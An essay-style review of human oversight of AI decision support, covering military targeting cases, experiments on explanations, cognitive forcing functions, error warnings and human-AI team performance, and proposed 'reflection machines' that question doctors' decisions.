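Defenders of faster systems can use the same minute to argue their case. If the object had been a missile, a crew that waited for certainty might have died. Suppose that a missile would kill 20 soldiers and an aircraft carries two people. If p is the probability that the object is a missile, firing leads to fewer expected deaths when 20p > 2(1 − p), which is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Waiting for near-certainty would therefore lead to more expected deaths than firing on fairly weak evidence. The directive's exemption for defence against sudden or massed attacks reflects this.

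But the calculation doesn't supply p, which depended on what missiles Iraq had and how many friendly aircraft were flying nearby. The Tornado's crew died partly because the people who set the criteria paid too little attention to these facts. People can still have time to judge such matters before a battle, even when automation leaves them none during an attack.

The case for speed is weaker for Lavender. The sources said the army often attacked marked men at home with their families, so nobody's survival depended on approving a name in 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes. A commander might answer that a militant left alone today may fight tomorrow, and that slower reviews mean fewer targets, but this is as much a reason to hire more reviewers as to shorten reviews.

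People can also add errors of their own. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because they needn't protect themselves and don't feel fear or a desire for revenge. One of Abraham's sources similarly said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Defenders of human judgement can accept that soldiers make terrible mistakes. Ramos (2026) opens his case for it, *We Shot the Wrong People*, with one his own Ranger platoon made twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Nobody has published a comparison of Lavender's 10% error rate with that of analysts working without it, so whether the machine was better or worse remains untested.

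Some opponents of autonomous weapons think such a comparison wouldn't settle the matter. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that even if machines saved lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. He thought a person should make that decision and take responsibility for each life taken. His view goes further than Wood and Rebera's answerability argument, whose requirement a commander might meet by taking responsibility for a whole system.

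If machines really are more accurate, following the principle leads to more mistakes. If analysts choosing 37,000 targets without Lavender would have been wrong 12% of the time instead of 10%, insisting that they decide would have put another 740 people wrongly on the list. Someone who holds Heyns's view has to accept this or say how large the difference must be before they would give up the principle. They can also reply that the comparison leaves out the option of attacking fewer people and examining each case properly.

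Heyns's argument applies less to missile defence than to Lavender. An interceptor fired at a missile isn't meant to kill anyone, so the machine that launches it doesn't decide whom to kill unless it makes a mistake, and a slow human decision could get the people it defends killed. Lavender listed people the army intended to kill. Anyone who thinks killing requires a responsible human decision has as much reason to object to a 20-second approval as to a weapon with no operator, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds hasn't considered the person.

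## Tools that make people think before accepting advice

With 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds, that officer would have time to consider the person but might not use it. Designers have therefore developed cognitive tools: procedures, interfaces or exercises that support a person's own reasoning instead of replacing it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes tools that get people to weigh the evidence themselves from tools that help them understand the machine and how reliable it is. Explanations, the tools designers propose most often, are of the second kind.

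### Explanations can persuade

A machine learning tool might advise a loan officer to refuse an application and give the reason as "three missed payments in the past year". The explanation is meant to help the officer accept the advice only if the reason is good, but people may find advice more convincing simply because it comes with a reason.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with early experiments that seemed to favour explanations. People with explained advice did better than people working alone, but the machine was more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, and the machine alone would have scored higher still. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the machine did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews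 of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The machine was correct on about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

Some participants saw the machine's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words that most influenced the recommendation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and confidence level were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the machine alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence level alone on any of the three tasks.

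Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations helped people cope with the machine's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious to a human reader. Poor explanations don't seem to have been the main problem, since results were no better when one of the researchers picked the highlighted passages by hand.

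*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people overrely on advice when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. An explanation should then help only if it makes checking easy. Consistent with this, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

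Explanations are likely to help more with factual mistakes than with the ethical part of a decision. If an explanation lists three missed payments, the loan officer can check them in a minute and might find that they belong to another customer. But the explanation doesn't give the officer a similarly quick way to decide whether they should count against someone who was in hospital.

### Teams against the better of the two

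Bansal and colleagues' participants, working with the machine, did better than either people or the machine alone, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone and how well they did together.

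To combine results from such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how widely individual scores vary. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

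When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the comparisons involved creating, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Decisions about bail, loans and insurance claims are all choices between fixed options.

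Whether people or the machine performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and equally accurate advice for different tasks. People alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the machine 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

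This finding conflicts with the advice of Zerilli and colleagues to use a tool in high-stakes decisions only if it is significantly better than people. Under that rule, adding a person would on average make the machine's decisions worse. The conflict may arise partly because Zerilli and colleagues were worried about people becoming complacent over months or years of working with a machine, while most experiments last an hour or less.

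In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor showing the machine's confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates that analysis for generative AI only and covers 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. That doesn't show that explanations help people spot errors, because where the machine is better than the person, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree would also increase the gains. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers.

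For an organisation that must have a person decide, the comparison with people alone may matter more, and on average people do better with the machine than without it. But an organisation that adds a reviewer to make a machine safer needs the two together to do better than the machine alone. On average they don't when the machine is already better than the person.

### Three ways to hold back advice

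*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that explanations disappoint because people rarely study them. It draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Examining every explanation would take slow thinking, so people form a general impression of how good the machine is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. They may even take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent.

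Medicine offered a possible remedy in cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick judgements at the moment of decision. A doctor might have to go through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. In software that gives advice, a cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes a person think before they can accept it. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them:

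- Deciding first: the person makes a decision without help, then sees the machine's advice and may change their mind.
- Waiting: the person sees a message that the machine is processing the image, and the advice appears after 30 seconds.
- Asking: the person sees the advice only if they click a button to request it.

People who decide before seeing the machine's advice can't anchor on it, and may be curious about why the machine disagrees. Green and Chen's experiments had already found that people made better decisions in this order. Making people wait for the advice gives them time to form a view they can compare with it. Showing advice only on request draws on evidence that people resist advice they didn't ask for, and those who click to see it may pay more attention to it.

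### One question about a plate of food

Judges and doctors are hard to recruit for experiments, so Buçinca and colleagues chose a task that anyone could do. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to swap the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates for one with few carbohydrates and a similar flavour. They chose the ingredient and then its replacement from separate lists of about ten options each.

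For example, a participant who has to decide before seeing the machine's advice might be shown a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli. She chooses to replace the rice with cauliflower. The machine then lists the ingredients it has recognised, chicken and broccoli, and suggests four replacements for the broccoli, each with an estimate of how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar it would taste. She can now keep her answer or change it.

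Buçinca and colleagues designed all of the machine's errors the same way. It failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, such as rice, and gave sensible-looking advice about the one with the next most. Anyone who compares the machine's list of ingredients with the photograph can see the mistake. But a participant who sees the advice immediately, with its figures for foods such as broccoli, may never make that comparison.

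The machine was simulated, so the researchers could fix its accuracy at 75%. They analysed answers from 199 Mechanical Turk workers, after excluding people who had often picked ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant answered two blocks of questions, each with a practice question followed by 12 real ones, and usually had a different interface in each block. Besides the three forcing functions, the researchers tested one interface without advice and two that showed the advice and explanation immediately. One of those two also showed the machine's confidence when that confidence was low.

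### More errors caught, no better overall

| | No advice | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, machine wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the machine's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
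| Got both choices right, machine wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the machine was wrong, people with a forcing function followed its advice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. They also found the right ingredient more than three times as often. However, people who never saw the advice did much better than either group on these questions, so the forcing functions undid only part of the damage done by bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so an organisation can't use this experiment to choose between them.

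Overall accuracy did not improve, because the machine's advice was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, and people seem to have lost some accuracy on the rest. When the machine was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% with a forcing function, by a rough estimate from the rounded averages in the table. In 100 questions, people using a forcing function would correct about five more of the machine's errors but get about four more questions wrong where the machine was right.

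The share of the machine's errors that reviewers corrected (c) rose from 8% to 27%, while the share of its correct answers that they rejected (f) rose from about 28% to 33%. If the machine is wrong a quarter of the time and c is 27%, review reduces the number of errors only if f is below 9%. Participants were far above that, and they were right 57% of the time, compared with 75% for the machine. Still, if following a bad recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one, as in the loan example, it is worthwhile to correct five more errors for every four more good answers rejected.

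On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing functions as significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were small and not significant. Later papers often repeat the claim that people disliked the designs that worked best, but it rests mainly on correlations in which people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Those correlations could reflect differences between people as well as between designs, since someone who trusts machines in general would also follow bad advice more often.

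### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the tools helped some people more than others. They used four questions to measure each participant's need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort, and split the participants into a high and a low half.

When the machine was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of the high group who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. In the low group it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions mainly benefit people who already have an advantage. But both groups found the right ingredient much more often (from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group), so part of the difference between them comes from the harder step of finding the best replacement. The paper doesn't report a direct test of whether one group benefited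 more than the other.

When the advice appeared immediately, the high group had also followed the machine's wrong choice of ingredient more often than the low group, 77% of the time compared with 50%. The low group's other mistakes were mostly their own. So an organisation can't avoid overreliance just by hiring people who like to think. The high group trusted the forcing functions less and were less keen to use them, while the low group rated both kinds of interface about equally. The researchers suggest that stricter designs might suit people who don't enjoy mental effort, since these people seem not to mind such designs.

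### What later studies found

*AI Watchdog* reports the later result most relevant to ethical decisions. In its experiment, 373 people received an AI system's recommendations while making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from the recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that a patient's file, unlike a plate of food where the rice is visible, contains nothing that plainly contradicts a wrong estimate of risk. If so, people who are made to pause still have nothing to check the recommendation against.

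The evidence from medicine was already mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases did. But *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors, cites a 2014 controlled trial in emergency medicine titled *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*.

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. The machine suggested an answer with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more, so making people work things out is not always better than helping them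 check. This supports the cost-benefit account, because in these tasks a full explanation makes the answer easier to check than a partial one does.

Text written by language models poses a different problem because it often contains no single recommendation to hold back. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) adapted forcing functions for people who use generated text to create content, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applied them to AI-proposed plans for a piece of writing. The wording of an answer can also affect how critically people read it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. *AI Watchdog* mentions another experiment in which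 people made better judgements when the system phrased its assessment as a question, an idea that reflection machines take further. It also notes that forcing functions have mostly been shown to help with single decisions, whereas people talk to a language model over many turns.

### Telling people that the machine makes mistakes

Adding a warning takes much less work than redesigning an interface. The AI Act's clause on automation bias also relies on awareness, so experiments with warnings help to show how much that clause can achieve. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three such experiments, which used an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. In the first phase, they classified 60 samples with a machine's recommendations, which were wrong for all ten samples with a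 particular 60–40 split and right for the rest. In the second phase, they classified 25 more samples without recommendations.

The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of describing the machine. Some participants read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included people who read the warning but never had the machine's help. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample on which the machine was wrong. (The figures for the second experiment average two similar groups.)

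| Experiment and group | Errors with the machine on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: warning, never had the machine | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend telling people the error rate instead of the accuracy. The first experiment gives this only modest support. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors in the later half of the first phase than the group given no figure, but it did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group. In the second experiment, the general warning clearly helped.

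The third experiment repeated the second with more people, and the warning made no significant difference while the machine was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the samples in question, which people without the machine found easy. After the machine was switched off, the warned participants no longer did significantly worse than people who had never used it, but the unwarned participants still did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the machine's bias. The evidence for this is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other in this phase either.

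People knew roughly how often the machine was wrong. In the first experiment, the group that wasn't told its error rate estimated it at 22%, when it was about 17%, and still followed much of its bad advice. Knowing that about one recommendation in six is wrong isn't enough to identify the wrong ones. A loan officer who reads "this system makes mistakes" likewise has to look at the file to find out whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

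In the first experiment, participants who read a warning about errors were about as accurate as the others when the machine was right, so the warning seems to have raised c without raising f. That may be because the task was easy enough for people who doubted the machine to see the answer themselves. In a harder task, doubt might also lead them to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people trusted a fair model less after an explicit warning about bias.

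### Time, annoyance and the routine click

Forcing functions take time, and the total grows with the number of cases. The Cigna medical director who refused 121,000 claims in two months would have needed about 1,000 more hours if the software had made her wait 30 seconds for each. The same wait would be impractical for a Patriot crew with one minute to decide, because it would use half of that time.

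*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which is about medical emergencies, cites an experiment suggesting that people under time pressure may balance speed and accuracy better if they see advice before deciding. It also describes two studies of extra time. In one, people saw a prediction at the start, and those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from it when it was wrong. In the other, people decided first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the machine's recommendation. These results suggest that extra time weakens the influence of whichever answer came first, the machine's or the person's own.

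Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only where they are likely to help, which could save organisations time. Bansal and colleagues had already tried something similar with explanations. Their software gave reasons for one answer when the machine's confidence was high and for both answers when it was low. For the reviews, the less confident half of the machine's recommendations contained seven of its eight errors, so its confidence was a good guide to where people should look. Participants agreed with the machine less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer isn't enough to find the right one. The same approach would miss errors made with high confidence, which may be the ones people most need to catch.

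Dislike of forcing functions matters most when people can choose their software, but a bank can require its officers to use one. People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 70% of those who got the hand-picked explanations for beer reviews found the machine's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, yet they were no more accurate. Still, officers who resent a step can get through it without thinking, for example by reading email during a required wait, or by entering "refuse" every time they must decide first and then accepting whatever the machine recommends.

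Habit could have the same effect without any resentment. Buçinca and colleagues' participants took about 15 minutes, so they had little time to develop a routine. A loan officer would go through the same step thousands of times. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue, in which physicians see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. In interviews for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, some cancer clinicians described colleagues who found it easier to click and move on than to verify an AI tool's results. Researchers would need to follow users for months to learn whether a forcing function would slow such colleagues down or become another step they click through.

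Unlike waiting for the machine's advice or asking for it, deciding first leaves a record of the officer's own judgement. If an officer's first decisions match the machine's no more often than chance would predict, but the final decisions nearly always match, the machine is making the decisions. If the first decisions are all the same, or take two seconds each, the officer is probably skipping the step. If officers make their first decisions sincerely, an organisation would get the independent opinion that blind reviews provide on every case, without hiring a second reviewer.

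Experts may also respond differently from workers on Mechanical Turk, but bad advice can mislead them too. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detailed results of the mammogram study that the EDPS cites. When the suggested classification was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, while that of very experienced ones fell less, from 82% to 46%. The radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which would have given them a reason to trust the system. The study did not address whether deciding before they saw the suggestion would have protected them.

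### A test on ethical decisions

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, such as whether a photograph showed rice or whether a sample contained more dark cells than light ones. This let them count how often people followed bad advice. They would have no such answer for whether to lend to someone who missed payments while in hospital, so they could not make the same count.

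An alternative is to measure how far the advice moves people's decisions. Suppose loan officers review the same borderline files, and the machine's advice on each file is assigned at random. If they lend in 60% of cases when it recommends lending and 40% when it recommends refusal, the advice shifts their decisions by 20 percentage points. A forcing function that cut this to 10 points would make the officers more independent, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, because they might be ignoring good advice.

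Researchers would learn more by varying the machine's reasons for refusing a loan. In some files, the refusal could rest on another customer's debts, and in others on the applicant's own. Officers who disagree about whether to lend can still agree that another customer's debts are no reason to refuse. With a useful tool, refusals based on another customer's debts would influence officers less, while other refusals would influence them about as much as before. Researchers could test for discrimination in the same way, by giving different officers files that are identical except for the applicant's gender.

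The participants could see everything they needed on the plate, but in an ethical decision the most important fact may be missing from the screen. Several people interviewed about kidney allocation asked for information they hadn't been given. A test could put the applicant's hospital stay in a letter that loan officers have to open, or make it available only through a call to the applicant, and record which officers look for it. A tool that leads more officers to learn of the stay has improved their review, even if they then disagree about the loan.

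Deciding first protects people from anchoring on the machine's answer, but they may anchor on their own first reaction instead, a risk that the meal task couldn't reveal. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals tended to favour applicants of their own nationality, and stating a decision before seeing a fair model's advice might make them hold on to that preference. To check, researchers would have to compare first and final decisions separately for each group of applicants. If the gap between groups is wider when professionals decide first, the tool has increased the influence of their prejudices while reducing their dependence on the machine.

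The participants should be people who make such decisions for a living, working at their normal pace for long enough that the extra step becomes routine. They should also have to explain their decisions to the applicants, since judgement includes answering for the result. Independent readers who don't know which participants used the tool could check whether each explanation mentions the applicant's circumstances or only repeats the reason given with the machine's advice.

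## Reflection machines in medical decisions

A loan officer who decides before seeing the machine's advice can still hold on to a mistaken first reaction. A reflection machine questions the decision-maker's reasoning after the decision and doesn't recommend an answer. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding one to the decision support systems that doctors already use. The existing system would still recommend a treatment, and once the doctor had chosen one, the reflection machine would ask about evidence against that choice.

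Doctors don't always look for such evidence themselves. In two experiments published in July 2026, physicians decided whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither in the second. Both times, the physicians trusted the classifications and did not use the available information.

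### A missed diagnosis

The Sint Maartenskliniek, a Dutch hospital, has a decision support tool for chronic low back pain. Doctors can't find the cause in 85% to 90% of people with this condition, and the treatments they propose vary widely. New patients fill in questionnaires, and the tool makes predictions for each of them using data on how earlier patients were doing a year after treatment. It shows the surgeon how likely the patient is to do well or badly with spinal surgery, with a programme that combines physical and psychological treatment, or with only advice and ordinary physiotherapy.

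Haselager and colleagues describe a 40-year-old man who had been in pain for over a year. He took morphine, couldn't work, needed help getting dressed and felt depressed. The pain got worse after 500 metres of walking and spread to both legs, but the leg pain went away when he rested. He tended to lean forward and found walking downhill harder than uphill. The tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and after discussing this with him, the surgeon sent him to the combined programme. He became more positive but was still in pain. Then a physiotherapist on the programme thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that can press on the nerves to the legs. A scan confirmed it, the man had surgery, and three months later he had no symptoms.

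The tool's estimate may have been accurate. If 28 of every 100 patients with his questionnaire answers do well after surgery, he could have been one of the 28. The way he walked set him apart, and Haselager and colleagues think the low estimate made the surgeon less aware of it. They also warn that patients will find it hard to leave the non-surgical path, because the physician assistants who see them there know less about when surgery helps.

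With a reflection machine, which is hypothetical in this example, the visit might go as follows:

1. The decision support tool estimates a 28% chance of benefit from surgery.
2. The surgeon chooses the combined programme.
3. The reflection machine takes the patient's details, the tool's estimate and the surgeon's choice, and displays a question, such as "His leg pain stops when he rests. What could explain that?"
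4. The surgeon orders a scan, or keeps to the plan with a better reason for it.

The question does what the physiotherapist did, but before the man starts a programme that won't cure him.

### Finding the right question

Haselager and colleagues suggest three sources of questions: the weakest evidence for the doctor's decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation, such as a test nobody has done. They plan to use probability theory to tell weak evidence from strong.

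The likelihood ratio, a standard measure of evidence, compares how common a symptom is among people with a condition and people without it. Suppose that 60% of back patients with stenosis have leg pain that stops with rest, compared with 10% of the others, giving a ratio of 6. If one in ten patients like this man has stenosis, the odds are 1 to 9 before the surgeon considers the leg pain and 6 to 9 afterwards, so the probability rises from 10% to 40%. The leg pain is strong evidence for the alternative. If depression is equally common in both groups, its ratio is 1, and it does not help to distinguish between the conditions. A surgeon who chose the combined programme partly because the man was depressed would be relying on weak evidence.

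The same calculation shows which missing evidence matters. If a scan is positive for 90% of patients with stenosis and 20% of those without it, a positive result would raise the probability from 40% to 75%, and a negative one would lower it to about 8%. Either result could change the decision, so a missing scan is worth asking about, unlike a missing test whose results are equally likely with or without stenosis.

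Haselager and colleagues say that the decision support tool would ideally have suggested surgery, but that many factors in back pain are hard to quantify and unusual cases provide too little data. The system can still ask a question instead of recommending the scan, because a question requires less data than a prediction. A tool needs results from many similar patients to estimate the man's chance of recovery, but only a textbook link between leg pain and stenosis to ask about that symptom. However, somebody must have entered the leg pain in a form the machine can use, so it can't ask about the pain if the man mentioned it only in conversation.

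### A prototype and a pilot with 20 people

The same research group had built a first prototype in 2022. It covered two medical and two legal cases, each with four possible answers. One patient was losing weight involuntarily, and the possible causes were colon cancer, depression, an overactive thyroid and type 2 diabetes. One legal case was about whether the suspect in a shooting had acted in self-defence. For each case, a simulated decision support system recommended an answer, the user chose one, and the prototype responded with one question. The user could then keep or change their answer.

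To choose a question, the prototype compared the user's answer with other information about the case. It gave each feature, such as a symptom, a number between −1 and 1, with negative numbers for features known to be absent. If the user's answer has n known features with values a₁ to aₙ, and the values in the comparison are b₁ to bₙ, the prototype's confidence in the answer is

1 − (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / 2n.

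Suppose a family doctor diagnoses flu in a child with stomach ache. Flu has values of 0.8 for fever and 0.4 for tiredness. The child's record has −0.6 for fever, because the child has none, and 0.4 for tiredness. The differences are 1.4 and 0, which gives a confidence of 1 − 1.4/4, or 65%. Fever accounts for all of the mismatch, so it is the best subject for a question. If the prototype found no feature that cast enough doubt on the diagnosis, it would only display "Are you sure?"

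The prototype made three such comparisons. The first was with the case description and the second with the software's recommendation. The third was meant to use an alternative that the prototype had worked out itself, but the researchers used the software's recommendation again. So when a user accepted the recommendation, the second and third comparisons found no difference and produced no questions. Only the comparison with the case description could challenge a user who had relied too much on the software and accepted bad advice. When a user rejected the recommendation, the second and third comparisons produced questions that favoured it.

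The researchers tested the program itself by running it 50 times with randomly generated values. They wanted possible questions to have a confidence score below 25%, the chance of guessing one of four answers correctly. About nine in ten of those based on the case description did, compared with about one in five of those based on the recommendation. However, each description deliberately included features of all four answers, so no answer could fit it well, which lowered the scores. The test shows that a program can produce varied questions from very little medical or legal knowledge, but not that the questions are good.

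A pilot study with 20 participants looked at their sense of agency, or how far they felt a decision was their own. It found no clear trend, which did not surprise the researchers given the small sample. The cases had no correct answers, so even a larger study using them could not have measured accuracy. A later study of software that deliberately slows diagnosis involves medical students and clinicians. The researchers were still collecting data when they described it.

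Haselager and colleagues want future tests to measure reliance on the decision support system, both kinds of error, the time each decision takes, and doctors' experience of the questions. Other work proposes a questionnaire on how much people engage with a decision, because no simple measure exists. But doctors may not know how carefully they thought, so hospitals would learn more by giving them cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong and counting how many errors they correct with and without the questions.

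### Evidence for both sides

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a related design, "evaluative AI", in 2023. The doctor suggests a possible diagnosis, and the system lists the evidence for and against it without recommending anything. The surgeon in the back pain case could enter "pain without a known cause", see that the leg pain fits poorly, and then try another diagnosis.

This approach removes the recommendation that doctors might anchor on, but the surgeon has to think of stenosis before the system can show evidence for it. A reflection machine can point to an alternative the doctor has overlooked, but only after the doctor has seen the recommendation. A combined system could let the doctor explore the evidence first, then ask about the strongest alternative the doctor did not try.

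In a 2023 study, Cabitza and colleagues gave physicians evidence both for and against a decision. The evidence did not make the physicians more accurate, although they liked being encouraged to reflect.

A system could also play devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the person decides. If the surgeon chose the combined programme, for example, it would argue for surgery. This can help people correct bad decisions, but it can also lead them to abandon good ones, particularly if a language model writes the arguments. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, warns that fluent writing can make wrong output seem credible and so discourage the critical thinking the output was meant to support.

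A question may carry less of this risk because it leaves the doctor to draw the conclusion. The designers of the 2022 prototype chose questions over statements because they expected questions to engage people more. The experiment by Danry and colleagues mentioned earlier gives this some support, as people judged better when a system phrased its explanation as a question. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of support for high-stakes decisions and found that AI-generated questions were among the most effective at reducing overreliance when the AI was wrong. But so were written explanations and confidence levels, which are simpler to provide. The questions may also have lowered people's trust in the system.

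The wording of a question affects how much thought a doctor needs to answer it. "Which finding would change your mind?" requires more thought than "Are you sure?" In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues drew on Socratic questioning to classify the questions a system could ask clinicians. Two medical and three educational researchers commented on the taxonomy. Designers can use it to write questions, but it has not yet shown which ones improve decisions.

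### What overseers ask for

Unlike these designs, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) began with overseers' own wishes. The study held four workshops, each with three people who had experience marking students' work in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each. They then discussed what would have helped them and designed an interface on paper.

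Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results, which they found slow and frustrating. Afterwards they thought it better to check a selection, such as answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and narrowly failed tests. One participant looked for undeserved full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the system had wrongly failed and enjoyed the task more. Overseers who can choose what to check may therefore look for the errors they find most rewarding to correct. Protecting students from failing unfairly is a defensible priority, but the university should choose it knowing that undeserved passes will get less attention.

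The participants wanted a clear role, a meaningful contribution, information about the AI system's strengths and weaknesses, and contact with other people. Two groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark so that the interface wouldn't draw them back into marking everything. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. Participants also added filters, confidence scores, progress bars, reminders to take a break and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues, and one group wanted a penguin that danced when a student answered well.

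A machine that asks a question after every decision would fit badly with these wishes. The participants wanted to choose which cases to examine closely. Some also wanted to question the AI system about its reasons, as they would a colleague, whereas a reflection machine questions the user. Doctors are in a different position because they can't skip most patients to concentrate on the doubtful ones. There were also only 12 participants, aged 20 to 32, none of whom worked in medicine, and the workshops did not test whether the participants' designs led to better marking.

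Doctors' wish for meaningful work matters for oversight. Faas and colleagues connect it to fitting intentions, one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, because people who find a task worthwhile are more likely to want to do it properly. Doctors have a reason to take the machine's next question seriously if they see that an earlier one helped uncover a missed diagnosis, but not if they only ever see that the questions add a minute to the visit.

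### Whether the questions take over part of the judgement

Wood and Rebera's case for human judgement depends on people's ability to notice what matters in a situation. With a reflection machine, people do less of this noticing themselves. If the machine flags the leg pain and the missing scan, critics can say that the surgeon is answering prompts rather than exercising judgement.

The physiotherapist also pointed out something the surgeon had missed, and the surgeon still seems to have exercised judgement by listening. Asking for help is often part of good judgement. But the physiotherapist could consider any explanation that came to mind, while a reflection machine can raise only the alternatives it has data on, of which the prototype had four. A surgeon who relies on the machine to notice problems may gradually stop looking for alternatives it cannot raise.

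The absence of a question can mislead too. If the machine asks a question only when it detects a conflict in the evidence, a surgeon who gets no question may conclude that the decision is sound, although the machine may lack the relevant fact. Asking a question every time avoids this, but a trivial question can give the same false reassurance.

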